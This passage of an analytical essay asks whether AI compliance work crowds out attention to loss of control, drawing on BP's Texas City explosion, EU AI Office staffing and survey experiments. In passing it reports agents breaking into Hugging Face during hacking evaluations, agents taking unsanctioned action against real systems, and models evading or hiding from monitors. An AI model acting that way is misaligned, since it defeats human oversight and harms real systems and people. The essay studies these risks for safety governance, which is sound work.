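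A test's format also limits what it can measure. A multiple-choice question can show whether a model knows what a monitoring program is, but to find out whether the model would switch one off, testers have to give it a task, a computer and an opportunity to do so, and then read the records of what it did. A set of exam questions is unlikely to include such a test, whoever wrote it.

By 2026, developers and outside evaluators were studying several of the subjects with zeros or very small numbers:

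- **Cyber offence.** ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face break-in, has 898 hacking tasks, compared with 31 questions in the six benchmarks.
- **Automated AI research.** METR and Anthropic had enough evidence to argue over whether Anthropic's models had crossed its threshold.
- **Evading oversight.** Anthropic's August risk report assesses its models' covert capabilities.

Tests can also produce evidence about risks they were not designed to measure, but this evidence is useful only if somebody reads the transcripts. The ExploitGym runs, for example, showed how agents behave when they find a way out. Schwab and colleagues report that across ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

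Interaction among agents is still poorly covered, and neither OpenAI's April 2025 framework nor Anthropic's policy singles it out for testing. OpenAI's agents built a shared message board, which is how the company learned how they would behave with one. Concentration of power and gradual loss of human influence are even harder to test for, because no laboratory test of a model can show who will control it or how much influence people will keep.

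Outsiders see these results mainly through separate risk reports and *system cards*, which developers publish with new models to describe the models' abilities, tests and safeguards. The contents of these documents depend largely on the company's own safety framework, so two developers may test for the same risk with different tasks and different passing thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment and existential safety, and surveys them about external testing before release and about internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places. A good grade reflects a company's practices and openness, but does not establish that its latest model is safe.

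The gap in public benchmarks is less serious for compliance with the EU's rules than it first appears. MMLU cannot be relied on to assess loss of control, but the Code does not require its signatories to use it for that. The AI Office may also learn from a developer's report how often a model evaded its monitors, while customers and other researchers see only what the developer chooses to publish.

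## Whether compliance work crowds out attention to loss of control

Compliance work crowds out work on loss of control if it takes staff, money or management attention that would otherwise go to that risk. Laws and public tests cover loss of control less thoroughly than privacy or bias, but that gap does not show crowding out, since people can neglect a risk without being busy with a different one.

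Testing the claim would require finding out what happens to work on loss of control when compliance work shrinks. Suppose a company spends 10,000 hours a year on AI compliance and 500 on loss of control, and a change in the law cuts the compliance work to 6,000 hours. If the company then spends 2,500 hours on loss of control, half of the freed time has gone there, and the crowding out was severe. If it still spends 500, compliance was displacing something else, perhaps product development. If it spends only 300, compliance had been helping the work on loss of control.

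### How compliance could take effort away, or add to it

The simplest way compliance work could crowd out work on loss of control is by competing for the same budget and staff. A company with three engineers who can test AI agents may assign all three to a bias audit because the audit has a legal deadline, leaving nobody to check whether an agent can get around its monitor.

A passed audit can also give false reassurance, even in a company with unlimited money. Managers hear that a system is "compliant" and conclude it is safe, although the auditor never examined whether anyone could stop it.

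Finally, people tend to work toward what is measured. If a manager's bonus depends on how many risk assessments the team completes, the team will prioritize those assessments. Loss of control has few accepted measures, so it rarely appears in anyone's targets.

There is also a good case that compliance helps. A company that has followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 should have a list of its AI systems, records of what they did, and somebody with authority to switch them off, all of which it would need in an emergency. A legal duty helps safety staff get a budget, because managers find it harder to refuse money for something the law requires.

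### The Texas City refinery

The best-documented industrial precedent is the explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). BP also commissioned a review from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker and usually called the Baker Panel. The panel studied safety management at all five of BP's US refineries but, under its charter, left the cause of the accident to others.

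Workers restarting part of the refinery after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm failed. When the tower overflowed, relief valves opened and the liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum that fed the stack.

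Refinery operators distinguish *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker, from *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP mostly measured and rewarded personal safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board collected figures showing how far BP's performance on the two had diverged.

| Measure at Texas City | Before the explosion |
|---|---|
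| Recordable injuries | One-third of the industry average rate |
| Incidents in which material escaped from equipment | Up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Process-safety tasks closed | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90% |
| Tasks closed after process-safety investigations | 33% at the end of 2004 |

The injury rate was a poor guide even to personal safety. The official US rate leaves out deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, the same year its managers reported their "best ever" injury rate.

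### Reassurance, bonuses and budgets

The evidence for false reassurance is unusually direct. According to a BP vice president, refining executives considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because personal injury rates had improved. The Baker Panel found that relying on injury rates gave BP a false sense of confidence. It also said that BP's safety audits mainly checked legal compliance and whether the required management systems existed, and did not appear to check whether those systems worked.

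Staff also treated paperwork as proof. The CSB found that they had:

- signed off the position of the trailers without a significant hazard analysis
- recorded overfilling the tower as something that could not credibly happen
- ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had completed

In 2003 BP stopped counting the closure of process-safety tasks toward bonuses, and the refinery's process-safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since. This fits the theory that measures steer effort, but it is one measure at one site, and managers were cutting costs at the same time.

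Those cost cuts are the main rival explanation for the neglect. Capital spending on safe operation and on health, safety and environmental requirements fell by 78% between 1992 and 2002. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. For 2005, BP's refining leadership asked for another 25% budget cut, and reversed less than half of it after the site's manager objected. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure had impaired process safety, but the Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects.

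The evidence that safety programmes competed with one another for staff time is weaker. The Baker Panel found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-intentioned initiatives, but said only that this "may have" undermined process safety.

Compliance did displace engineering at Texas City in another way. In July 2004 the site's managers presented a strategy of relying "wherever possible" on people and procedures instead of new hardware. They acknowledged that this left less margin for human error, but it needed less capital. They chose the compliance programme partly because it let them buy less equipment, so it did not use up money that would otherwise have gone to equipment.

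BP's managers enforced rules about everyday accidents but gave too little attention to the rule about catastrophes, a federal process-safety standard that had covered the refinery since 1992. After the explosion, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, identified 301 wilful violations, many of them of that standard, and BP paid a $21 million fine. The explosion therefore doesn't show that BP complied with too many rules.

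OSHA had made a similar mistake. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA noted afterwards that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and promised to consider catastrophic risk when deciding where to inspect. But between 1995 and March 2005 its federal inspectors carried out none of the planned, comprehensive process-safety inspections at any oil refinery. The CSB concluded that OSHA's targeting of workplaces with high injury rates, though important, had reduced its attention to rare catastrophes.

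### Safety work that does not make operations safer

Rae and Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) offers a general explanation for this pattern. *Safety work* is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury. An organisation can easily prove that it has done safety work, but the safety of its operations is extremely hard to measure, so proof of the activity takes the place of proof of the result, as with the signed-off review of the trailers.

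Rae and Provan do not say that organisations should stop doing safety work. Even when it prevents no injuries, it can help people make sense of an uncertain situation and convince outsiders that the organisation is doing enough. For example, a software supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might lose the customers it needs to stay in business.

Job titles are also an unreliable measure of effort. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety to others. They often could not say what a task was for, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. A company could similarly hire people with "AI safety" in their titles without giving any of them the power to stop a test.

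More recent research has examined whether such tasks get in the way of preventing deaths. For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety specialists and observed 11 building sites in North America. They use *clutter* to mean effort that takes time and attention without making work safer. Some clutter has little value in any form, and some starts as a useful measure but becomes wasteful because of how people apply it. In AI, for instance, a 40-page risk assessment might be worthwhile for an agent with administrator access but clutter for a spam filter.

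Raheemy and colleagues argue that clutter competes with work on the hazards that kill people and can make a site look safe when important controls are missing. They cite earlier findings that organisations find it easier to add safety tasks than to remove them, and that accidents usually prompt additions. They concede that the evidence does not yet establish that clutter causes serious injuries and deaths, and warn that a company that cuts too broadly may remove a protective measure.

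This matters for AI regulation because ISO/IEC 42001 and much of the EU's high-risk regime govern how a company manages risk. Provan and Rae spoke to inspectors in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session hosted by Comcare, Australia's federal workplace safety regulator. They asked what evidence the inspectors relied on when they tried to influence frontline work by regulating management systems. AI regulators could usefully ask themselves the same question.

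### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The comparison holds best on measurement, because complaints and biased decisions, like injuries, are frequent enough to count. An employer can cut the gap between its selection rates for men and women from eight percentage points to two without learning whether its hiring agent would keep running after an administrator tried to stop it. The employer is more likely to miss this if its risk matrix scores frequent complaints above a rare catastrophe.

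OpenAI and the refinery's owners also seem to have handled warnings similarly. Before the Texas City explosion, there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and the owners investigated none of them properly. OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but kept testing.

But the comparison also fails in several respects:

- **Known controls.** Engineers already knew that a flare would burn off escaping vapour, so money would have bought a solution. There is no equally well-established fix for a model that hides its behaviour. Extra money for loss of control partly pays for research that might not work.
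- **Existing data.** BP was already counting leaks, even though managers did not act on the numbers. Most companies that use AI have no comparable count of agents exceeding their permissions.
- **Legal duties.** BP was breaking a rule written to prevent catastrophes. An ordinary company that ignores loss of control usually breaks no rule at all.
- **Leadership.** The Baker Panel found that BP's refining business had no dedicated senior leader for process safety. Frontier developers have specialist teams for catastrophic risk and chief executives who discuss it in public.

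Texas City is therefore a good reason to expect false reassurance in AI, but it is much weaker evidence that a company with less compliance work would use the savings to work on loss of control.

### What staffing figures can show

The direct evidence from AI is thin, and none of it isolates the effect. The most specific figures come from the European AI Office.

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports, from a parliamentary reply, that more than 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit. The safety unit figure is slightly higher than the 36 that Stan reported in July, perhaps because the counts have different dates or include different people. In August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and compliance units at 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts expected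 across the two in 2027. That leaves roughly 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit, about as many as in the safety unit, which deals with cyberattacks and loss of control.

An even split of staff between the compliance and safety units does not show crowding out, and neither would a very uneven one, because crowding out depends on where a post would go if the compliance unit did not have it. Roughly half of the Office's staff work in neither unit. The European Commission lists four other units, including ones for robotics and health, and a spare post might go to one of those. Without the AI Act, the Commission would also have had less reason to create a safety unit, and the unit would have no legal powers.

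Money may not be the main constraint. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an earlier article, reported that the Office had more than 125 staff but had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Closing the compliance unit would not have produced suitable candidates for those posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that considers the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. This is evidence of a shortage, but it does not establish the cause.

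#### A test that the EU has made possible

Comparing attention to loss of control before and after the Digital Omnibus could come closer to an answer. The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027. Lawfare points out that the delay does not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. One kind of compliance work therefore became less urgent while the rules on systemic risk stayed in place.

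If compliance work crowds out attention to loss of control, the Omnibus's delay of the high-risk deadline should have led companies preparing high-risk systems to move staff or money to loss of control. But Hugging Face announced its break-in only 11 days before the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and that news could have prompted the same move. A researcher would therefore need to compare these companies with similar ones that had no high-risk systems, which heard the same news but got no relief from the deadline. The researcher would also need staffing and spending figures from before November 2025, when the Commission proposed the delay and companies could start slowing their compliance work.

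The same figures would be useful for developers' safety and compliance teams. A survey of AI governance staff could ask how many hours they spent on each kind of risk, and what they stopped doing when they took on a new duty. Asking only whether they felt overloaded would not show whether compliance work displaced work on loss of control, because staff with more free time might spend it on something else, such as a product launch.

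### The opposite worry

Many critics make the reverse complaint, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this "Distraction Argument" out in steps. Its first premise is that discussing existential risk has four effects:

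1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians focus their proposals on AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that, if these effects occur, the discussion distracts from real harms. The conclusion follows logically, but both premises need evidence.

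Swoboda and colleagues accept, for example, that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Even if such talk had brought in money, some of it could have paid for work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but the objection is sound. It also applies to the claim that compliance work crowds out attention to loss of control. Anyone who makes this claim has to show that organisations neglect loss of control, that compliance work causes the neglect, and that organisations would work more on loss of control if they did less compliance work.

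#### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming headlines change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

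The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and opening lines, one group about existential risk, one about immediate harms, and one about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

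The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the study ran many tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Scale | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (*p* below 0.01) | +0.25 (*p* = 0.01) |
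| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (*p* below 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points in the second study, and the drop narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. In that study, participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered immediate harms more likely.

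In the third study, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks rose by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but the increase was no longer significant after adjustment. Still, the experiments provide little evidence that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation.

These studies measured public concern, not how organisations allocate effort. A participant can rate both kinds of risk at eight out of ten, but a manager with three engineers has to divide them between the two. The participants also read five headlines once, which is a much weaker influence than years of lobbying or a chief executive's priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction.

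According to the 2026 overview, the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The overview also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Hoes and Gilardi's study offers little help with the compliance claim either, because its main results concern people who read about existential risk. Those results do not settle whether steady news about bias and privacy makes people less concerned about loss of control.

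### Ordinary companies

The simple claim that compliance work crowds out attention to loss of control is probably wrong for a company that only uses AI. Suppose the employer with the hiring agent has two people working on AI governance, and a change in the law frees half their time. They would probably spend it on customers' security questionnaires, privacy requests or the next product. The employer has no legal duty to study loss of control and few tools to do so.

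False reassurance is a more realistic danger. The agent might pass its bias audit as a tool that ranks applicants, and everyone would then regard it as approved. A year later the company might let it send email, and six months after that, run code. Each change would make the agent harder to stop, but the original approval would stay on file.

The standard answer to this in process safety is *management of change*, in which a company reviews the risks again whenever it alters equipment or procedures. The CSB found that BP did not formally review its budget cuts and reorganisations this way, and the law did not require it to. An employer could review the risks again whenever it gives an agent a new permission, and record on each approval what the reviewer did not examine.

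Both steps depend on compliance work that the company may already have done. Without a list of its agents and their permissions, the company would not know what to review. If an ordinary company cut that work to focus on loss of control, it would probably become less able to deal with loss of control. It would do better to spend an afternoon testing whether the agent stops when switched off in the middle of a task.

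### Frontier developers

Sharing a budget between compliance and work on loss of control matters more at a frontier developer, because few people can design a good test for deception or contain a capable agent. The same specialists may have to run the tests, explain them to regulators and answer an outside reviewer's questions.

However, much of large developers' compliance work is about loss of control, which the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both require them to address. For these developers, whether documenting work on catastrophic risk displaces doing it is a more relevant question than whether bias audits displace it. Rae and Provan draw this distinction between documenting work and doing it.

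OpenAI did not run its monitoring tool on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in, and compliance work could have made that gap either more or less likely to be fixed. An engineer who spent three weeks describing the tool for a regulator would have had three weeks less to extend it to those evaluations. But if the regulator had asked for a list of every test that the tool did not cover, the same work might have exposed the gap. Whether the document was worth writing would depend on what the regulator asked for and whether anyone acted on the answer.

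Some procedures direct effort towards the risk of loss of control. One example is OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts, which is a compliance procedure even though it isn't called one.

Product development probably competes for these specialists' time more than compliance does. At Texas City the pressure came mainly from budgets and production. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November because safety and security work needed to keep up, which suggests that the pace of development was the constraint. If so, lighter reporting duties would free some time, but work on the next release could easily absorb it.

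Developers could still copy one remedy from the refinery reports. The Baker Panel recommended that BP track process safety with both *leading* indicators, which measure whether safeguards are working, and *lagging* indicators, which count failures. For a developer, a leading indicator might be the share of agent tests that run under monitoring, and a lagging indicator might be the number of times an agent reached a system it wasn't allowed to access.

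Developers would need to choose carefully which numbers to reward. Texas City's 2005 business plan warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. A developer that paid bonuses for low escape counts could get fewer reports without fewer escapes. It would do better to reward teams for investigating each escape and fixing what allowed it.
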